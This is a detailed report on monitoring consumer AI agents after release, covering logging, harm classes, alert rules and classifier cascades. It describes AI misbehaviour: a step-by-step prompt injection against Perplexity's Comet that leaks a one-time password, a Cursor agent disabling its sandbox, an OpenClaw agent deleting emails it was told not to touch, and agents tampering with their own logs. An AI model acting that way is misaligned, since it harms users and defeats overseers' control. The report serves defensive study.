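# Monitoring AI agents after release on consumer apps and open platforms

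## Where consumer agents run and who can see what they do

An AI agent uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as browsing the web, sending messages, running code or making payments, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. A chatbot can describe flights to Lisbon, but an agent can also buy the ticket on the airline's site. By November 2026, Meta (Muse), OpenAI (dots), Anthropic (Duet), SpaceX (Grok Bot), Google (Gemini Spark) and Microsoft (Copilot) all offered personal agents. As von Thun noted in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026), some of these companies bundle their agents with products people already use: Gemini with Search and Android, Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Copilot with Office.

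There is no agreed definition of an agent, so figures on agent use may not be comparable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counts only systems that work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of their own, change something in their environment rather than only converse, and cope with vague instructions. A program that makes a single tool call is therefore an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under the Index's.

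Post-deployment monitoring means measuring what an AI system does, and the effects of what it does, once it is in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons for measuring again after release. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same model can respond differently to the same input. The report covers only the system and the components it directly interacts with. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed a broader scope, in which governments would link information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and impacts follow. The broader scope suits consumer agents better because the harm can fall on someone who has nothing to do with the system.

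The usual unit of monitoring is the session, one continuous run of conversation and actions by an agent for one user. A session's trace is the ordered record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that scores traces for signs of misuse or harm.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 sessions in a day and 20 of them are harmful. The prevalence of harm is 0.2%. If the monitor flags 16 of those 20, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,980 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate is about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, which here is 16 out of 116, or about 14%. A reviewer checking the flagged sessions would open roughly six harmless ones for every harmful one. This kind of monitoring requires someone to hold the session traces, and whether anyone does depends on where the agent runs.

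### Contained sites and open platforms

A contained site is a deployment inside one organisation, with known users, defined tasks, central logs and someone with authority to stop the agent. For example, a bank's staff might use an agent to check new clients' documents. An open platform is a setting where anyone can run, extend or interact with an agent and no single party governs all the agents, such as an extension marketplace, a social network or the public web.

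Even a contained site has blind spots. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that lists the agents on each company machine by user. It does not read what staff ask those agents, and it misses agents that run entirely in the cloud. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. But an employer can at least find the machine, ask the employee and change the rules.

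A consumer agent falls between the two settings. Its maker may have central logs and a way to stop the agent, but the agent works on websites whose owners have no agreement with the maker.

### Four forms of deployment

A user might ask an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under €200, pay with her stored card and email the itinerary to the friend travelling with her. Wherever the agent runs, the airline gets a booking, the bank gets a card charge and the friend gets an email. But who holds the record connecting those three to her request depends on where the agent runs.

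When the model's developer also hosts the agent, one company can hold the full record of what the agent does. ChatGPT Agent, as Staufer and colleagues describe it, works in a hosted virtual computer with its own browser. OpenAI can therefore log the user's request, the pages the agent opens, the buttons it clicks and the emails it writes, and can stop the session between any two steps. Who makes the software matters more here than where it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a terminal on the user's computer, but Anthropic can still link the agent's requests and follow a task from start to finish because it makes the product.

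A travel start-up might instead build a booking app on a model it rents through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The start-up can then log the whole trace. The model's developer receives model calls under the start-up's account, with many customers mixed together. Anthropic studied 998,481 tool calls from its own API and reported that it had no reliable way to group such requests into sessions. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through. In the Lisbon case, the developer might see an instruction to press "buy" and never learn whether the airline issued a ticket.

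How much the developer keeps also depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can keep their content out of those logs but are then responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This zero-retention option covers ordinary model calls but not OpenAI's dedicated endpoint for agents. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks under zero retention judged each interaction separately. It previewed an automated system that looks across related interactions and passes back only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic instead required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic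 requires data logs* (2026).

Agent software such as the open-source program OpenClaw can also run on the user's own machine and call a hosted model. The browser and saved passwords then stay on the user's machine, and a website the agent visits, such as an airline's, sees the user's home internet address. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the company hosting the model can see the text going in and out, the time and the account, but not the agent's actions, its tools or any rewriting of text on the way to the model. The paper also assumes that the host's log includes a session identifier, which looks optimistic given Anthropic's account of its own API. If a hosting company such as OpenRouter serves an open model, that company has the log, and the model's original developer has no record of the agent's use.

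Finally, she may download the model as well. The agent takes the same steps, but no company receives a model call. Chocron and colleagues excluded such agents from their tracing method, which relies on a vendor's logs. If the software kept a complete trace, it is only on the laptop.

The table gives the usual position of five parties under each form.

| | Developer hosts the agent | Third-party app on a developer's model | User's machine, hosted model | User's machine, downloaded model |
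|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Sees whole sessions. Can halt one or close the account. | Sees model calls under the app maker's account; keeps them only if the contract allows. Can refuse calls or cut off the app. | Sees model calls under the user's account, not the actions that follow. Can refuse calls or close the account. | Sees nothing. Cannot stop the agent or recall the model. |
| App maker | Same company as the developer. | Sees whole sessions if it logs them. Can halt one or bar a user. | Sees only what the software reports back. Can change later versions. | Sees only what the software reports back. Can change later versions. |
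| User | Sees what the product displays. Can usually stop the agent or withdraw its access to mail and cards. | Sees what the app displays. Can usually stop the agent or withdraw access. | Can read local logs and files. Can end the program. | Holds the only full record, if there is one. Can end the program. |
| Visited website | Sees requests and purchases, occasionally with a signature from the agent's maker. Can block or ask for confirmation. | Sees requests that may resemble a person's browsing. Can block or ask for confirmation. | Sees requests from the user's own connection. Can block or ask for confirmation. | Sees requests from the user's own connection. Can block or ask for confirmation. |
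| Regulator | Sees what the company publishes or hands over. Can act against the company. | Has two companies to question. Can act against either. | Can question the model's host, and the user once someone has identified her. | Can question only the user and the visited sites. Has no company to order to stop. |

The user's row overstates what users of many products can see. Of the 30 products in the Index, 10 showed detailed action traces and another 6 showed summarised reasoning. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while 4 that act autonomously documented none. Staufer and colleagues used public documents up to the end of 2025, so they may have missed undocumented controls and could not cover agents launched since. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners. Six of the 13 interviewees did not consider their agents transparent, three thought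 them partly so and four were satisfied. Among survey respondents, 47.7% wanted greater transparency about the agent's activity. Consumers who don't work with software probably follow less of what an agent did than these practitioners do.

An airline or a bank can see every request to its own site but not the instruction behind it. Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have begun restricting agents' access to customer accounts, according to HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos*. The banks had noticed activity they considered suspicious, and they could not easily tell whether the customer had asked for an action or the agent had misunderstood. Blocking agents avoids this problem but also stops actions that customers did request.

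Regulators mostly see what companies show them. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) describes how the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, talks to firms that launch agents in the UK, gives feedback where services fall short, and gathers evidence for guidance due in spring 2027. This allows it to supervise companies and products, but does not give it a live view of sessions. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that deploy AI systems are primarily responsible for privacy-sensitive deployment decisions and are expected to identify the risks beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this arrangement works less well for agents, because it is difficult to specify in advance what personal data they will process or why. For example, the booking agent might open an old email to find a passport number and come across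 the friend's as well.

Chocron and colleagues use the term "observability gap" for the difference between what outsiders can see and what the model's host can see. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. No one connected the agent to OpenAI until the two investigations converged. Both companies have security staff, unlike the friend who receives someone else's itinerary.

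### What NIST AI 800-4 found

Practitioners were describing this split well before the current personal agents came out. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, collects what they said. The team started with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, on which they also consulted three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a session of NIST's AI Consortium. (Those figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. The report catalogues what specialists found hard, based on notes rather than recordings, and does not estimate how often monitoring fails.

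The authors sorted monitoring into six categories. For the flight-booking agent they would come out roughly as follows:

- Functionality: does the agent still pick the right date after a model update?
- Operational: does the service stay up across all its servers?
- Human factors: can the user tell what the agent booked, and is the result any good?
- Security: can a malicious web page redirect the agent, or a thief use it to spend from stolen cards?
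- Compliance: does the agent's handling of passport details meet data protection law?
- Large-scale impacts: are travellers better or worse off once millions of them book this way?

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' remarks than of the papers, which focused more on security. Both had less on operational and compliance monitoring.

The workshops and the papers agree closely on visibility. Developers do not know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them monitor that use and report back. Even a willing company may be unable to share its logs, because they contain personal data or because it has promised its business customers privacy. Workshop participants also had trouble assembling logs from separate parts of their own infrastructure. One participant described open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as "harder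 to monitor and impossible to retract".

The incentives to fix this are weak. Participants said that customers must want monitoring enough to pay for it, that companies have little reason to report incidents, and that competition rewards moving fast. Disclosure can also create legal risk or reveal trade secrets. Srikumar and Nguyen add that a bank logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its client-onboarding agents would face impractical storage and processing costs, and that the data would still be spread across several actors who do not share it.

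A bank has its own clients to protect, but the maker of a consumer app has less reason to pay for evidence of harm to people who are not its customers. Some companies monitor anyway, and Anthropic points out that its figures on agent use exist because it chose to build the means of collecting them. If anything, this supports the participants' complaint, since a company that had chosen otherwise would have had no such figures to publish.

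### Unknown users, open-ended tasks and people with no channel

At a contained site, the person behind a session has a known name, job and manager, but the provider of a consumer agent has only an account, which may belong to a child, a doctor or a fraudster. One NIST workshop participant remarked that knowing who is using a system "changes the stakes", and Rao and colleagues identify an open gap in how to learn this without capturing identifying information. A single operator (the person or organisation that sets an agent running) can also run many agents at once. When people use an agent through a third-party app, the model's developer may not even see their individual accounts.

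When an agent has a defined task, a monitor can compare its session with that task. An agent that checks clients' documents has no reason to buy a plane ticket, and a simple rule can flag the purchase. A personal agent may have good reason to buy a ticket, read a medical letter and email a stranger within the same hour. Whether those actions are harmful depends on what the user wanted, which the banks could not establish. Monitors also have to judge a widening range of actions. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of tools used by agents that edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

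The people an agent can hurt at a contained site are often colleagues or clients, who know where to complain. On the open web, an agent also reaches affected third parties, people who neither use it nor have a contract with its provider. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's servers. The owner of those servers sees the traffic at once but cannot find the account behind it. For 21 of the 30 products in their Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of disclosing that an AI is acting, so someone who receives an agent's messages may not realise there is a provider to complain to.

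## Deciding what counts as harm and what to record

A company that holds its agents' traces has to decide what to look for in them. One option is a list of harmful subjects. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, uses eleven categories, including cyber attacks, self-harm, privacy and manipulation. That works for text, but an agent can empty the wrong folder without mentioning any of those subjects. For agents, sorting events by who caused them and who gets hurt is more useful.

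### Six classes of harm

When a user misuses an agent, the request may look mild while the tool calls show the misuse, for instance when the same message goes to hundreds of strangers. An agent that refuses to talk about a harm can still cause it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that refuses to describe malware may still run a command that downloads and starts it. An action can also be harmful even when the user has permitted it. *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, gives the example of a user who explicitly asks the agent to send a sexually harassing text.

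An agent can also exceed its authority even when nobody is attacking it. A useful signal is that the agent tries another route after being refused. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that monitoring systems should treat this as a red flag. He was commenting on an OpenAI agent that had accessed Australia's Medicare website.

In a prompt injection, an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The signal is an action whose target appears in a web page or email the agent has just read but not in the user's request. The agent can also exceed its authority in the same session. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which a web page carried a hidden command for the agent in Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor's sandbox, a restricted area for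 running code, blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

Harm to the user includes lost money and files, which show up in tool results, and psychological harm, which is harder to detect in a trace. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) counts it as psychological harm when an AI fosters emotional dependence by presenting itself as human, for example by claiming to grow as a person through its conversations. A monitor can look for such claims, or for attempts to discourage the user from seeing friends. Dependence usually takes weeks of sessions to show, but a user can mention suicide in a single message, which needs a much faster response.

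Signals of harm to third parties include messages to people outside the user's contacts and a rising count of requests to one website, especially once the site starts returning errors. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour, which would be obvious in the agent's own trace.

Some harm appears only when many small events are added up. Roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Arora said that none looked suspicious individually. In such a case, a single trace may contain no sign of harm and be useful mainly for the identifiers and counts needed to combine sessions later.

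### Why a monitor needs a written boundary

Arora argues that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". If nobody has written down what an agent may do, a monitor can only compare its actions with a vague idea of good behaviour.

Consumers rarely write down what an agent may do for them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", a request that sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the user's identity documents. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) adds that an agent that hasn't worked for someone before tends to interpret such requests broadly.

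Some gaps in a user's request are harmless for an agent to fill. If a user asks the agent to put her hotel's address in tomorrow's calendar entry, it has to look up the address in the booking confirmation. *MobileGrail* treats this as filling in a missing detail within the user's authority. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward her itinerary to an outside address, that is a new instruction and the agent needs her permission to follow it.

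*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle incomplete requests, running 48 tasks on 20 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). When the request omitted the restrictions, agents still finished 77.5% of tasks, against 77.0% with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. Agents were scored on restrictions they hadn't been told about, so the drop isn't evidence of disobedience. It does mean that task completion is a poor indicator of whether an agent stayed within limits the user had in mind. Across all the incomplete requests, agents on three of the four harnesses asked a clarifying question in only about one run in ten.

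In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set an agent's boundaries with a short "authorization contract" that states the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that fall outside it. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and ran them 6,864 times in a test environment. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%), so a monitor that checks only for attacks would miss much of the problem. More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it caused no direct safety or privacy harm.

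The tasks came from known failures, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. It may also be too low for these tasks, since the scoring counted only forbidden actions listed in advance. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), but this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the difference.

Asking users about everything would probably fail too. Gal Weizman, whose team tested the coding tools, told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" when a tool asks whether to trust a project. A consumer app would do better to set defaults for common tasks and ask only before actions that are costly or hard to undo. *Delegation Rights* (2026) also proposes that users know what data they are exposing and for how long, and be able to withdraw permission without closing the account.

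### What to put in the trace

Proposals for what agent logs should contain overlap a good deal. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) groups the contents into context, inputs and results, running costs, and any reasoning the model exposes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds the verdict of any rule that checked an action, the identity of any human who approved it, and the software versions involved. The sizes below are order-of-magnitude estimates for each step.

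| Field | Use to a monitor | Storage | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, account, session and step | Puts events in order and allows counting across sessions | Tens of bytes | Daily routine |
| Request and boundary | Shows what the user authorised | Up to a few kilobytes, stored once | Plans and worries, sometimes health or debt |
| Proposed action and its details | Shows what the agent tried to do | Up to a few kilobytes | Contacts, purchases, searches |
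| Content the agent read | Shows where an injection came from | Kilobytes for text, megabytes for screenshots | Often the most: private letters, balances, other people's data |
| Result | Separates attempts from completed actions, and shows refusals | Bytes to kilobytes | What the user bought, sent or deleted |
| Rule verdict and approval | Shows who or what allowed the action | Tens of bytes | What the user agreed to |
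| Model, tool and extension versions | Connects a fault to an update | Tens of bytes | Little, unless the combination is unusual |
| Link from an action to its cause | Separates the user's instructions from a web page's | Few bytes, but hard to work out | How her accounts and activities connect |
| Model's reasoning | May show a plan before the agent acts | Kilobytes, sometimes more than the rest of the text | Guesses about her that she never stated |

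*AgentTrace* (2026) includes the agent's reasoning in its log format, but *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may be off limits under a model provider's contract. For a consumer service, keeping the reasoning only for flagged sessions seems a reasonable compromise.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests protecting privacy by storing hashes of an action's details and outputs. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. An investigator can use hashes to confirm that two records match, but cannot read a hidden instruction from them. A service could keep the original text for a few days and then replace it with hashes.

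Storing logs is affordable for a small service. Fully specified runs in *AM-Bench*, which had a five-minute limit, used about 107,000 tokens on average. At four bytes a token, each run takes roughly 0.4 megabytes, so 10,000 sessions a day would produce 4 gigabytes and 100 million would produce about 40 terabytes, before any screenshots. The true figure for text could be lower, because harnesses often resend earlier text with each model call. Searching the logs costs more. OpenAI's review of recent agent incidents covers 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express. Running classifiers on live sessions adds to the cost.

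The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Investigators found that about one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had tried to tamper with their activity records. A common format would help when several companies each hold part of a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one, but its status was still "Development" in April 2026.

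### Sampling and tiering

Srikumar and Nguyen point to how network engineers handled a similar problem with internet traffic, by logging perhaps one packet in 1,000. Sampling like this works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If 20 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, a one-in-1,000 sample contains ten sessions and has about a 2% chance of including any of the 20.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend tiering, or recording more where the risk is higher. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the tiers on the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and what tools and memory the agent has. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. A service might keep full traces of sessions with irreversible actions, brief records of reversible ones such as adding a label, and a random sample of the rest to check for anything that should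 have been in a higher tier.

A company can assign a tier to an agent that only summarises meeting notes. A personal agent may summarise a page and make a payment in the same session, so its tier has to depend on the actions it takes. That means keeping the full trace until the session ends before deciding what to discard.

### "Sort out my inbox"

For this request, an app could combine its defaults with one or two questions to the user and arrive at the following boundary:

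- The agent may use this mailbox until 6 p.m. today, and no other account.
- It may read and label messages, and archive promotions more than 30 days old.
- It must ask before deleting, unsubscribing, replying or forwarding.
- It may not read login codes or change passwords or forwarding settings.

If the agent then tried to delete some old promotions, the log might contain this record:

```
Time              9 November 2026, 14:02:31
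Session and step  7f3a, step 41
Request           "sort out my inbox"
Boundary          inbox rules, version 3
Proposed action   delete 38 messages
Prompted by       step 40, list of old promotions
Rule verdict      refuse: deletion needs confirmation
Confirmation      none
Result            nothing deleted
Message text      hashes only
```

Three alert rules could run on records like this:

1. If the agent deletes, sends or forwards anything without a matching confirmation, stop the session.
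2. If the agent meets a refusal and acts on the same messages in another way within ten steps, hold the action for review.
3. If an action's target, such as an address or website, comes from something the agent read and is absent from the user's request and contacts, hold the action and ask her.

The rules will raise false alarms. Rule 2 would flag an agent that archives old promotions because it cannot delete them, even though the boundary allows archiving. Rule 3 would flag every unsubscribe link, although the agent has to ask about those anyway.

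In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, made a similar request. She told an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox but deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. A log that included the result of each action would show whether the emails were deleted.

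Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Compaction shortens an agent's earlier context to make room for more, which can remove an instruction. Rule 1 would have caught the first deletion if the rule and the boundary had been in separate software that could refuse the action.

### The Comet attack as a log

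In July 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave found that they could hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, with a comment on Reddit. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration in which the user did nothing beyond asking for a summary. With the alert rules above and a boundary limited to reading the page, the log would have looked like this:

| Step | Action | Prompted by | Alert |
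|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a Reddit post and its comments, including one hidden behind a spoiler tag | User's request for a summary | None |
| 2 | Open the user's Perplexity account page and copy her email address | Hidden comment | Rule 3 |
| 3 | Begin a login with that address, so that Perplexity emails a one-time password | Hidden comment | Rule 3 |
| 4 | Open Gmail, where she is already logged in, and read the password | Hidden comment | Rule 3 |
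| 5 | Post the address and password as a reply on Reddit | Hidden comment | Rule 1 |

The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account. Rule 1 on its own would fire only at the last step, which is too late unless the monitor checks actions before they happen. Rule 3 could stop the attack at step 2, but it depends on the "prompted by" column, which Comet could not fill because it passed the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's instructions. A monitor could estimate the column's entries by searching the page for the addresses the agent was about to visit. Tiering by request would also fail against this attack, because Partnership on AI lists summarising content as low-stakes.

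Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work in August 2025, but further tests showed that it was incomplete too. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommended labelling page content as untrusted, checking each action against the user's request, asking before sensitive actions, and keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a post by one of the Comet researchers.

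Browsers differ widely in how much they let an agent access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven of them in January and February 2026. Under the same-origin policy, browsers stop one website from reading another's content. In Atlas's agent mode, they used an injection to get around the policy and steal data from another site. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack if an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could do less.

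Later tests found more weaknesses. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack through browser extensions that could affect agents in Chrome, Edge and Comet, among others. Both are researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals succeed against real users.

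A monitor can recognise an injection too late to stop it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs put disguised code in an email, and Manus warned the account's owner only after running it. The flaw has since been fixed.

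## Scoring sessions as they happen

To stop an attack like the one on Manus, a monitor has to score each action before the tool call runs, and a consumer service needs to do this in every session. Using a second language model to score each action is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

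Companies use a cascade to reduce the cost of scoring sessions. A cheap check scores every session, a more capable model examines only the sessions that the check flags, and people review those that are still flagged.

### A cascade on live traffic

Anthropic has published figures for a cascade it tried on real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to recognise content that a written set of rules forbids, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scores exchanges, meaning a user's message together with the model's reply, as follows:

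1. While Sonnet writes its reply, a probe (a very cheap check, explained below) keeps a running score of how harmful the exchange looks. If the score stays under a threshold, nothing else happens.
2. If the score crosses the threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.
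3. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses to continue.

Anthropic ran this as a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The classifier therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. The probe can be oversensitive because users notice a refusal but not an escalation.

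This system ends with an automatic refusal. Human review comes afterwards, for decisions that a program shouldn't make alone, such as closing an account. Human review is the hardest stage to expand. Srikumar and Nguyen compare it with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewers also need to know the subject, since someone checking an agent's flagged emails may have to distinguish a firm payment reminder from harassment.

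### Text classifiers and activation probes

The first check can be a small language model trained to classify text. Anyone with access to the text can run one, including a start-up that rents its main model through an API. The check can also be very simple. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguard for biology starts with a fast classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology, and a model that uses more compute then judges whether it is harmful.

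Even a small classifier has to process every word, though. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. Only around 10% of traffic reached the larger one, but the smaller one accounted for about 77% of the total computation because it ran on everything.

A probe avoids most of that cost by reusing work the main model has already done. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

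p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers find w and b by training on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. Anthropic also averages the score over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe needs the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can use one. An app maker that rents a model has to rely on text classifiers or on whatever checks the model's developer provides.

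Google has also put probes into the version of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

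The error rates varied a good deal with the type of request:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turned harmful over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The last row matters most for agents, whose sessions usually run to many steps. Probes can also miss harmful requests in very long inputs. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of them, while the probe in the table, which takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. Kramár and colleagues tested only what users sent to the model, so their results don't show how well a probe would judge an agent's own actions.

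### Why the overhead fell

The first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs that came in between, with the cost of the older design set at 100:

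| Design | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 test attempts | Queries refused on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Reading requests and replies together made the system more robust but required more compute. The cascade and more efficient software then reduced the compute needed, and the probe cut what remained by a factor of eight. An overhead of 3.5% of the original 23.7% would be about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure.

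The improvement in robustness is less certain than the savings. The vulnerability rates for the last three designs are based on two, five and one discovered vulnerabilities, too few to rank the designs. Anthropic also says the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The table above lists 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third.

The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model, and many consumer agents run on cheaper models. The figure also covers screening only for weapons. A service that also wants to detect unauthorised payments, harassment and injections would need more probes and more calls to the second classifier. The probes would cost almost nothing, but the extra calls would add to the cost.

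### Ten million sessions, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a consumer service handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its first check uses little compute and has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The service sends every session this check flags to a second model, which also has 90% recall but a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
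|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | n/a |
| Flagged by the cheap check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by the second model | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

The lightweight check correctly passes 99.9% of harmless sessions, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because harmful sessions are so rare. If 0.2% of sessions were harmful, as in the small service described earlier, about 64% of its alarms would be correct.

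The second model makes human review feasible. At ten minutes a session, reviewing everything the first check flagged would take about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing the 181 sessions left after the second model would take about 30 hours, or four people. But adding the second model means the service misses 19 harmful sessions a day instead of 10.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. The second model must be no more likely to flag a harmless session that the first check has flagged than any other harmless session, and the same must hold for harmful sessions.

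In practice, the two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A nurse asking about lethal doses could set off both checks, as could a student attacking a practice website. If the second model wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions it received, 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would fall from 45% to about 4%. In the worst case, it would flag all 10,000 harmless sessions. It could still have a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, because that rate allows 100,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

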